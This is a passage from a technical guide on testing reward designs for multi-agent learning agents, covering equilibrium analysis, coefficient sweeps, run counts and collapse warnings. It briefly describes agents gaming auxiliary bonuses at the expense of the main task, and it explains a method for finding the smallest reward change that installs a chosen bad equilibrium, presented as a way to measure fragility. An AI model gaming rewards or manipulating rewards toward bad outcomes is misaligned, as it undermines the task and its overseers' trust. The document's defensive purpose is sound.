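| Bonus of 0.1 for A | 0.4 | 0 to 0.8 |

The designer cannot certify that the equilibrium survives the bonus for B, even though the bonus is smaller than the estimated gap. To certify this, the designer would need the estimated gap to exceed the bonus plus twice the error, which here requires an error below 0.1. Even a bonus that favours A would not rule out a tie.

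These ranges assume the worst combination of errors. If ±0.2 is a 95% confidence interval for each payoff and the errors are independent and roughly normal, the interval for the gap is about ±0.28. A gap of 0.3 is then barely distinguishable from zero, but the gap of 0.2 that remains after the bonus for B is not.

The errors matter even more for predicting which equilibrium a population reaches. The estimated gap when both play B is 0.5, so A spreads if more than 62.5% of a large population starts with it, and the bonus for B raises that boundary to 75%. This shift is far smaller than the uncertainty about where the boundary lies, since within the errors the boundary without the bonus could be as low as 12.5%, or A might never spread.

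More simulation narrows the ranges. One standard rule in Wellman and colleagues' survey gives the number of playthroughs for each combination as

*m* = *r*² ln(2*N*/δ)/(2ε²),

where *r* is the range of payoffs in a single playthrough, *N* is the number of payoffs to estimate, ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance that any estimate exceeds it. With payoffs between 0 and 4, eight payoffs to estimate and δ at 5%, an error of 0.2 takes 1,154 playthroughs per combination and an error of 0.1 takes 4,615. An error of 0.01 takes about 461,000, so checking very small terms in this way is expensive.

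The rule is cautious, and the data often support a tighter estimate. The designer can use bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the recorded payoffs, with repeats, and recalculating the result each time. Wellman and colleagues tried this on a two-bidder auction with only 20 playthroughs per combination. A bound calculated in advance allowed errors of about 5.6 in each payoff. With bootstrapping, they estimated with 95% confidence that a bidder could gain at most 0.72 by leaving the estimated equilibrium. The true figure was 0.01.

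Errors in the estimated payoffs can also hide an equilibrium. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove that with enough samples, every true equilibrium very probably appears among the approximate equilibria of the estimated game. If the errors are at most 0.2, the designer should therefore keep every outcome that no agent seems to gain more than 0.4 by leaving. Some of these will not be real equilibria, but no agent's actual gain from leaving one can exceed 0.8.

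### Find the smallest change that installs a bad equilibrium

A designer can also pick an outcome to avoid and look for the smallest change in rewards that would produce it. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for two-player zero-sum games with one or more states. The method searches for new rewards that make a chosen pair of strategies the only equilibrium, while minimizing a measure of the change, such as the sum of the changes to individual payoffs. The designer can also restrict the size of the payoffs and the first player's average payoff.

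A solution exists only if the target equilibrium has both players using the same number of actions as each other in each state. For example, suppose one player mixes two actions and the other always plays one. The first player must be indifferent between its two actions. If the equilibrium is unique, the second player must strictly prefer its single action. The first player could then change its mix slightly and the second would still play the same action, which would be another equilibrium.

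The only other condition is that some allowed average total payoff lies strictly within the limits. If each payoff must stay between −*b* and *b* and the game lasts *H* steps, those limits are −*Hb* and *Hb*. Together, the two conditions guarantee a solution.

For the simple sum of changes, most of the calculation is a linear program, a kind of optimization that standard software solves quickly. Its constraints make every action in the target equally good and every other action worse by a small margin. Wu and colleagues then add a tiny random multiple of a generalized rock-paper-scissors game, which rules out other equilibria without moving the target. The calculation took roughly ten seconds on a laptop for games with 512 actions per player.

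One example adds fire and water to rock-paper-scissors. In the original equilibrium, players choose fire and water a third of the time each, and rock, paper and scissors a ninth of the time each. To make all five equally likely, the method triples the payoffs when fire meets water. Two payoffs change by 2 each, for a total change of 4. Each change is as large as the whole original payoff range, which runs from −1 to 1.

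A defender can measure fragility by the smallest payoff change that would make the bad outcome the only equilibrium. If all the auxiliary terms and estimation errors together change the payoffs by less than this amount, they cannot make the bad outcome the only equilibrium. They might still make it one equilibrium among several, so the defender should also calculate the smallest change that would make it an equilibrium at all.

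Wu and colleagues also consider a cost that weights each payoff change by how often the players receive that payoff. When the target is a single pair of actions, this cost can be zero, because it may be enough to change payoffs that nobody receives at equilibrium. A defender who monitors only the payoffs agents receive would miss such a change.

The method does not cover the stag hunt, which is not a zero-sum game, but the calculation is easy by hand. Changing one payoff of one agent by just over 1 can make joint foraging the only equilibrium, while making joint hunting the only equilibrium takes a change of just over 3. In each case, the change must exceed the gap of the equilibrium being removed, so joint hunting, the better equilibrium, is also the more fragile. Neither threshold can be used to predict the effect of a bonus that keeps both equilibria and only moves the boundary between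 their basins.

### Why a distance between rewards is not enough

Comparing two reward functions directly would be quicker than solving a game. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC for this purpose. It first replaces the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ by action *a* with

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)],

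where E is an average over random states *S* and *S*′ and random actions *A*. This cancels any potential-based shaping. Raising the potential of *s*′ by 1 adds γ to the first term and subtracts γ from the second. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

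Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits how much a single agent loses by optimizing one instead of the other, provided the sample covers the moves the agent will make. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) define a family of distances that also average over the next states each action can lead to. They prove upper and lower limits on an agent's worst-case loss, so that loss is small if and only if the distance is small. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

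These guarantees do not hold for groups. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, the EPIC distance between an agent's reward with and without a hunting bonus of 0.1 is only 0.016, if each combination of the two agents' actions is treated as a single action and all four combinations are equally likely. Yet the bonus reverses the outcome for a population that starts with 74% hunters.

The guarantee for one agent still holds in this example. With 74% of the others hunting, an agent that picks the wrong action under either reward loses at most 0.06. But that calculation keeps the others' behaviour fixed. When they learn too, the small differences can add up to a different equilibrium.

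Even a distance of zero doesn't guarantee that agents will reach the same equilibrium. Shaping leaves both distances at zero, yet it changed which equilibrium Devlin and Kudenko's agents reached. A 4% cut in all payoffs also gives a distance of zero, but it can make hunting collapse among agents with an entropy bonus.

A large distance can be equally misleading. Giving an agent an extra reward of 10 whenever its partner hunts produces an EPIC distance of 0.32, twenty times that of the hunting bonus. The agent's own action doesn't affect whether it gets this reward, so its best replies stay the same. Skalse and colleagues list the multi-agent setting as future work.

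### When there are too many strategies to tabulate

Critics can object that real agents have far too many strategies to reduce to a table. Even with a short list of strategies, the number of combinations grows very quickly as agents are added. Ten agents with five strategies each have 9,765,625 combinations, or 1,001 if the agents are interchangeable.

Checking a particular equilibrium takes much less work than filling in the table. If all ten interchangeable agents use the same strategy, the designer needs the payoffs for that outcome and for the four outcomes in which one agent switches to another strategy, five combinations in all. Finding the equilibrium usually takes more simulation than checking it.

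Wellman and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the rest of the table. The first replaces a large group with a few players who each stand for many agents, while still calculating what happens when a single agent deviates. Brinkman (2018) used this method to model financial markets of up to 216 agents as games with four or six players, and found that the error was small compared with the markets' variability. The second fits a statistical model to the simulated payoffs and uses it to predict the missing ones.

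A harder problem is that the list may omit the most attractive deviation. In the three-bidder auction, a bidder who alone switches from 30% to 50% loses 7.3. When Wellman and colleagues added a strategy of bidding 40%, they found that switching to it loses only about 1.0, whereas interpolating between the original strategies would have predicted a loss of about 3.7. The gap computed from a restricted list is an upper limit on the true gap, because adding strategies can never make leaving less attractive. Once the designer has ruled out estimation error, a profitable deviation in the table shows that an outcome is not an equilibrium. If the table contains none, a strategy missing from the list could still be profitable.

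Designers usually use reinforcement learning to search for the missing strategies. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the designer solves the small game, freezes all agents but one at the solution, and trains the remaining agent to maximize its reward. The designer adds the trained strategy to the list and repeats the process until new strategies bring little or no gain. To check a reward design, the designer can train the agent with and without the auxiliary term. Because the other agents are frozen, this is a single-agent problem and takes much less compute than training the whole group. If the search finds no better strategy, however, the learning algorithm may simply have missed one.

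Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that little theory connects the equilibria of a restricted game to those of the full game. Adding strategies can even make the restricted game more misleading for a while. In one of their examples with four strategies, when the restricted game includes only one, an agent can gain 3 by switching from its solution to a strategy outside it. The possible gain rises to 4 with two strategies and 5 with three, and falls to zero only when the fourth is included.

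## Checking a reward design by simulation

A designer can use deviation gaps to work out which equilibria a reward design allows, but not how often learning agents reach each one. Finding that out requires training the agents many times, changing the rewards or the conditions between batches of runs.

### Remove each term, then vary its coefficient

The team trains agents with the complete reward design, then removes one auxiliary term at a time and repeats the runs with the same starting policies and settings. If the usual outcome changes, the removed term affects which equilibrium the agents reach.

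Removing one reward term at a time can miss the influence of two terms that have the same effect. Suppose 74% of a large stag hunt population hunts at the start, and the designer adds two separate bonuses of 0.1 for hunting. Hunting spreads if the starting share of hunters is above 75% with no bonus, 72.5% with one, or 70% with both. Removing either bonus alone doesn't change the outcome, but removing both makes the whole population forage. The designer should therefore also train agents on the main reward alone, and with each added term by itself.

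The team next sweeps each coefficient over several orders of magnitude, for example −0.1, 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With a single hunting bonus, the same population forages at the first four values and hunts at the last two, so the switching threshold lies between 0.01 and 0.1. Four more tests, each at the geometric midpoint of the remaining interval, narrow it to between 0.037 and 0.042. Real learning is noisier than this example, so the team has to run each value many times. It will usually find that one outcome gradually becomes more common than the other over a range of coefficients.

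The sweep of coefficients has to include zero, to provide a run without the bonus for comparison. In Wang's household tasks, the prediction bonus caused the same collapse at all three coefficients tested. A team that plotted only those three points would see a flat line and might conclude that the bonus had no effect.

Reversing the sign of the added term helps identify the cause of a change. When the original rewards are tied, coefficients of 0.001 and −0.001 lead to opposite equilibria. If both signs change the outcome in the same way, the cause is more likely something they have in common, such as extra noise in the training updates.

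Some terms matter only in combination. The next table shows what happens to a stag hunt population that starts with all hunters, depending on the entropy coefficient and a hunting bonus.

| Entropy coefficient | No hunting bonus | Hunting bonus of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | most hunt | most hunt |
| 0.28 | almost none hunt | most hunt |

A team whose design has the bonus and a coefficient of 0.27 would see no change from removing the bonus alone or from raising the coefficient to 0.28 alone, but doing both would end hunting. Weng and Lee found a boundary of this kind when they varied exploration and the temptation to defect together.

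Grids grow quickly as reward terms are added. Six terms make 15 pairs, and testing every combination of five values per term takes 25 settings for each pair, or 375 in total. It makes sense to start with pairs of terms that affect the same choice, such as a bonus for helping and a time penalty when helping takes an extra step.

To compare settings fairly, the team should switch off learning at the end of each run and test all the agents with the same amount of randomness, as Weng and Lee did for the last 5,000 of 100,000 steps.

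### Vary the starting policies and the mix of agents

Researchers usually repeat a training run with a different random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The seed determines a neural network's initial weights, but most untrained networks choose between actions almost evenly whatever the seed. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, agents that start out hunting about half the time learn to forage. Thirty runs with different seeds could therefore all end in foraging, and researchers would not discover that joint hunting is also an equilibrium.

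The team therefore has to choose some starting policies deliberately. It can train agents to imitate simple scripts that hunt 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, and then let them learn from the rewards. Policies saved from earlier runs are also useful starting points, especially if the team plans to retrain agents that are already in use.

Varying the environment does not replace repeating the training. *TANDEM* (2026), a paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning, compares methods that each trained on roughly 12,000 simulated worlds and faced 100 new ones in the final test. Every method used the same random seed, 42, for its initial weights and action choices. The researchers explain that they trained each method only once so that they could cover more worlds with a fixed compute budget. Their test measures how those particular policies handle new worlds, but not how often a second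 training run would end differently.

The mix of agents needs the same treatment. Six kinds of agent make 21 pairs, including pairs of the same kind. Tewolde and colleagues tested every match-up of their six language models because a model's behaviour with copies of itself may not carry over to other partners. For larger groups, the team testing the reward design can replace one agent at a time. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, one replacement made most groups fail.

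### Raise a coefficient and lower it again

To test for hysteresis, the team raises a coefficient in small steps within one run, then lowers it through the same values. A sweep with separate runs cannot detect hysteresis because every run starts afresh. If behaviour at a given value differs between the way up and the way down, the outcome depends on the coefficient's history. The 2017 paper *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* gives a two-agent example in which raising one agent's exploration and then restoring it leaves the pair at a different equilibrium.

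McWhorter and Fu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis*, ran such a test on a larger population. Each agent saw how many of its four neighbours had been vaccinated, decided whether to pay for a vaccine, and lost reward if it caught the disease in the simulated epidemic that followed. The researchers varied the cost of the vaccine relative to the cost of infection. As this relative cost rose, agents kept vaccinating for longer than if they had started at the higher cost. As it fell, they were slow to start again. The gap between the two paths appeared only at low levels of exploration, where it first widened as exploration increased, then shrank and disappeared.

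A gap can also appear because agents learn slowly. McWhorter and Fu say their agents have more than one stable outcome, but they also attribute the gap to memory that delays the change. Slow learning is a plausible explanation here because a vaccine is worth less when more neighbours have one. A stag hunt, by contrast, has two stable outcomes because each hunter makes hunting more attractive to the others.

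To distinguish the two explanations, the team can repeat the test while changing the coefficient half as fast, or wait at each value until behaviour stops changing. A gap caused by slow learning will shrink, while a gap between two stable outcomes will remain. The learning rate and exploration should stay constant throughout, because agents that have almost stopped learning will keep whatever behaviour they have. A comparison run of the same length with a constant coefficient shows how much behaviour would have drifted anyway.

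### How many runs are enough

Suppose a share *p* of training runs end in a bad equilibrium. The chance of seeing at least one such run among *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this to be at least 95%, the team needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*).

| Share of runs with the bad outcome | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 3 runs | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
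| 50% | 5 | 88% | 97% |
| 20% | 14 | 49% | 67% |
| 10% | 29 | 27% | 41% |
| 5% | 59 | 14% | 23% |
| 1% | 299 | 3% | 5% |

The hunting bonus of 0.1 changes the outcome for one starting share in forty. A team that picks starting shares at random would need to simulate 119 to have a 95% chance of including at least one that the bonus affects. The team would need far fewer runs if it had already located the boundary by analysis and chose starting shares close to it.

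Published work rarely comes near these numbers. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) reports three seeds, and *MAGIC* (2026), which studies multi-agent learning, reports five. Both papers compare the average performance of training methods, and a few seeds may be enough for that if the difference is large. A reward designer looking for a rare equilibrium would probably miss it with so few seeds. Even if all five runs end well, the true rate of bad outcomes could be as high as 45%, because at that rate five runs would all end well 5% of the time.

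Even average results can be misleading when they come from only a few seeds. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparisons using five runs per game on a set of Atari video games produced false positives, where random noise looks like an improvement, more than half the time.

Measuring how much an auxiliary term changes the risk of a bad outcome takes many more runs than seeing that outcome once. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 10% to 20% with a standard significance test, the team needs about 200 runs with the term and 200 without it. With only 30 of each, it can detect a change from almost never to half the time, but not a modest increase.

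### Report the outcome of every run

When runs split between two equilibria, their average may describe none of them. Wang trained an 8-billion-parameter model three times to reproduce correct predictions alongside its household tasks. The final success rates were 0%, 72% and 0%, compared with 33% by the same measure for the same model without this exercise. Two runs with the exercise failed completely and the third more than doubled the success rate, but a comparison of the averages, 24% and 33%, would show only moderate harm.

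Statistics that resist outliers make this problem worse. The economics survey describes the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues proposed it so that a few unusual seeds would not distort comparisons between algorithms. But if 27 of 30 runs succeed 80% of the time and three collapse to zero, the interquartile mean is 80%, because it leaves out the three runs that a test for other equilibria is meant to find.

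Peak scores can also hide a collapse. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* records each run's highest success rate during training and averages these peaks. By that measure, one of Wang's runs that reached 72% and then fell to zero would score 72%. The team should report both the peak and the final result.

A plot with one point per run is often enough. The team should decide in advance what counts as each outcome and report how many runs reached it. For instance, a run could count as joint hunting if agents hunt in at least 90% of test games. The team should also test each trained group on enough games to classify it correctly. Wang's regular checks during training used 32 tasks each, and even the average of the last six could be far off. For the 8-billion-parameter model without the exercise, that average was 33%, while a final test on 140 tasks gave 45%.

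### What to log during training

Final outcomes do not show why a group ended up where it did. Four kinds of measurement help explain this, and most of them take little compute compared with training.

**Each term's share of the variation within a group.** An algorithm such as GRPO responds to differences between attempts, so a term's size relative to the main reward can be misleading. The share of term *k* is its covariance with the total reward, divided by the variance of the total reward. The shares add up to 100%, although a term that opposes the others can have a negative share. Suppose four attempts earn the following rewards.

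| Attempt | Main reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.54 |

The bonus is never more than 6% of the main reward, but it accounts for 75% of the variation, so the training update depends mostly on the bonus. The team should calculate each term's share of the variation over the same values that the algorithm normalizes, which in Wang's software were the individual steps from all attempts. Wang proposes monitoring these shares but logged only batch averages, so nobody has yet shown how early such monitoring would reveal a problem.

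**The fraction of groups in which every attempt fails** is worth logging. In a run with eight attempts per group, Wang saw it rise from 50–60% to 100% and stay there as success fell to zero. In healthy runs it fell to about 25%. This measure would have missed the damage in the simulated web shop, where attempts earned partial scores, but the variance shares cover both cases. The fraction of groups in which every attempt succeeds is also worth logging, because length penalties can dominate in those groups.

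Simulation can test whether each agent contributes, since a team can earn a high reward while one member does nothing. Counting how often each agent acts would have revealed the search agent that its team stopped calling. A stronger check is to replace one agent with an inactive one in some test games and measure how far the main reward falls. If it doesn't fall, either the agent isn't contributing or the others can do its work.

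**Welfare measured on the main reward alone.** Total reward can rise because agents collect more of a bonus while doing worse at the task. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, use four measures from earlier work on shared resources:

- Efficiency is the total reward of all agents per time step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
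- Sustainability is the average time at which agents receive rewards. It is low if they use up a resource early.
- Peace is the share of time that agents spend in play, rather than suspended because another agent has tagged them.

With *N* agents whose total rewards are *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, equality is

*E* = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (2*N* Σᵢ *R*ᵢ).

If four agents earn 10 each, equality is 1. If one earns 40 and the others nothing, it is 0.25, although efficiency is the same. The formula works only when the total reward is positive, so it is unsuitable for games in which agents mostly lose.

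A group can also do well in normal conditions but fail when disrupted, so Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, compare disrupted runs with undisturbed ones. Their two agents share a tree with 16 apples, and the researchers track what each agent eats, how many apples remain, inequality, and how long agents go without food. They combine the resulting scores with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values, so one poor score lowers the result sharply even if the other three are good. For example, three scores of 1 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.78 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

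### An early warning of collapse

Wang also tested a rule for predicting the collapse caused by the prediction bonus. It raises an alarm once three conditions have occurred during a run:

- the model's choices have become less random
- it predicts its observations with at least 95% accuracy
- its attempts last at least 95% of the maximum length.

Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and applied the rule to 14 other runs. The rule flagged all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 training steps in advance. It raised one alarm among the 11 runs that did not collapse, for a model that turned out to perform somewhat below the baseline.

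All three conditions are necessary because healthy models also become less random. In one run, randomness fell very low just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. A low rate of invalid actions was not a reliable sign of health either. One collapsed model attempted invalid actions only 0.5% of the time, compared with 17.3% for a healthy model of the same size, but it visited fewer places, kept repeating its last action and completed no tasks.

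The evidence for the rule is thin. A rule that catches only 37% of collapses would catch three out of three 5% of the time. Wang did not apply the rule to five later collapses. It also does not cover the 8-billion-parameter runs that collapsed without a prediction bonus, because attempts in those runs did not reach the maximum length. The rule's conditions are specific to one bonus. For other terms, a reasonable equivalent would be an auxiliary signal close to its maximum while the main reward stays flat or falls, but this is untested.

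An alarm 13 steps ahead may also come too late to rescue the run. Wang counts the steps to the point where success has almost vanished, but success starts to decline well before that, and removing the bonus helped only before the decline. Saving the model regularly would let the team return to a version from before the decline and continue without the bonus.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can settle on a convention that fails with other agents. Melting Pot, a collection of test games for agents trained by reinforcement learning, checks for this by pairing them with agents they did not train with. Concordia applies the same idea to language models in simulated conversations.

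*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest with five kinds of situation, including haggling, collective action by workers and friends choosing a pub. Contestants wrote the code around a language model, such as its memory, and developed it on public scenarios. The organizers then tested the agents on scenarios the contestants had not seen, and the five best played against one another. Some agents did moderately well in negotiations but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms.

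Each test runs in either resident mode, where a few scripted agents join a majority of agents under test, or visitor mode, where a single agent under test joins a majority of scripted agents. A reward designer can use both modes to compare agents trained with and without an auxiliary term.

Suppose 20 agents play a stag hunt, and each keeps hunting only if at least 15 of the other 19 do. In resident mode, the hunters keep hunting if four of the 20 are scripted foragers, because each hunter still has 15 hunting partners. A fifth forager leaves each with 14, and they all give up hunting, so the number of scripted agents is also worth varying. In visitor mode, a hunter among foragers earns 0 instead of 3 until it adapts.

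Tewolde and colleagues also compared agents whose partner stayed the same with agents whose partner changed every round. Agents cooperated much less with changing partners, even though they could see how each new partner had behaved before. A team that tests only fixed pairs could greatly overestimate cooperation in a market where agents constantly meet new partners.

Tests with scripted partners miss a risk that matters for equilibrium selection, because those partners do not learn. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) notes that most multi-agent tests have this limitation, and that rules agents meet early can affect what they do later. If partners will keep learning after deployment, the team should let them learn in the test too, and judge the agents on the whole period rather than just the first few games.

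### Learning a reward from group outcomes

Instead of testing a handwritten reward, a designer could learn one from the outcomes the group should reach. Caftory and colleagues propose this under the name MARP, for multi-agent reward prediction. A program scores whole episodes on a measure such as efficiency and compares them in pairs. A neural network then learns to predict a reward for each action, so that the better episode has the higher total. If the totals for two episodes are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the predicted probability that the first is better is

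exp(*s*₁)/(exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂)).

The agents train on the predicted rewards while the network continues to learn from new episodes. In Harvest, where apples grow back faster near other apples, agents trained on the original reward with PPO always ended up overharvesting. With MARP, they learned to sustain the supply. One version of the network had learned to predict less reward for eating an isolated apple.

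The outcome still depended on the measure being optimized. When one version of MARP optimized only efficiency, equality steadily declined, whereas optimizing efficiency multiplied by equality kept both high. A team that uses a learned reward should therefore also log measures that the reward does not include.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also ranked episodes with their resilience score and learned rewards from the ranking. Combining the learned reward with the agents' individual rewards reduced the number of runs in which the apples ran out.

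MARP does not replace the other tests. Caftory and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, with results from one game, similar agents and five runs per setting. An outcome that occurs in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of not appearing in any of five runs. The program also ranked episodes by exact formulas, and human judges would be less consistent.

In their comparison, agents trained on the original reward with deep Q-learning first overharvested and later learned restraint, but those trained with PPO never recovered. A team should therefore test with the algorithm it intends to use, and train for long enough to see whether a bad outcome is temporary.

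### Cost and remaining gaps

The full plan takes a lot of computing time for large models. Each of Wang's runs took 18 to 24 hours, and those with the two larger models used eight GPUs. At eight GPUs per run, 29 runs would take about 4,200 to 5,600 GPU-hours, and doing all 29 for each of six values of one coefficient would take about 25,000 to 33,000.

To save compute, a team can run the wide sweeps on a small model or a simplified game, then use the large runs for the settings where the outcome changed. This can miss problems that appear only at scale. Training on correct predictions caused no collapse in Wang's 4-billion-parameter model, but it led to collapse in two of three runs with the 8-billion-parameter model. The team should therefore test the final design with repeated runs at full size, even if it can do only a few, and report how high a failure rate those runs cannot rule out.

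Other people's agents are harder to account for, because a team cannot test against partners that don't exist yet. The team can cover some of the possibilities with scripted partners that behave in a range of ways, including hostile ones, but a good result applies only to partners similar to those tested.

Simulation results also become outdated, because a new version of the underlying model changes the starting policy and an update to the training software can change how it normalizes rewards. A team can keep a short set of tests near the thresholds it has found, where small changes are most likely to alter the outcome, and repeat them after every update.

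Even a thorough simulation leaves out things that real users and competitors do. The team can partly make up for this by releasing the agents to a few users first and logging the same measurements as in training. If the agents behave differently than they did in simulation, the thresholds found there may not apply.

### What regulators ask for

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced official guidance for organisations on deploying agents responsibly on 22 January, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, lists tests before deployment that cover the agents' entire workflow and the multi-agent system as a whole. It also lists a gradual rollout that initially limits access to certain users or features.

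These recommendations concern baseline safety and security, and whether agents and controls work as expected. A coefficient sweep would fit under tests of the multi-agent system, but a company could follow the recommendations as summarized without varying any reward terms. Computer Weekly reports that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which developed the framework, is also writing specific guidelines for testing applications that use AI agents, which may add more detail.
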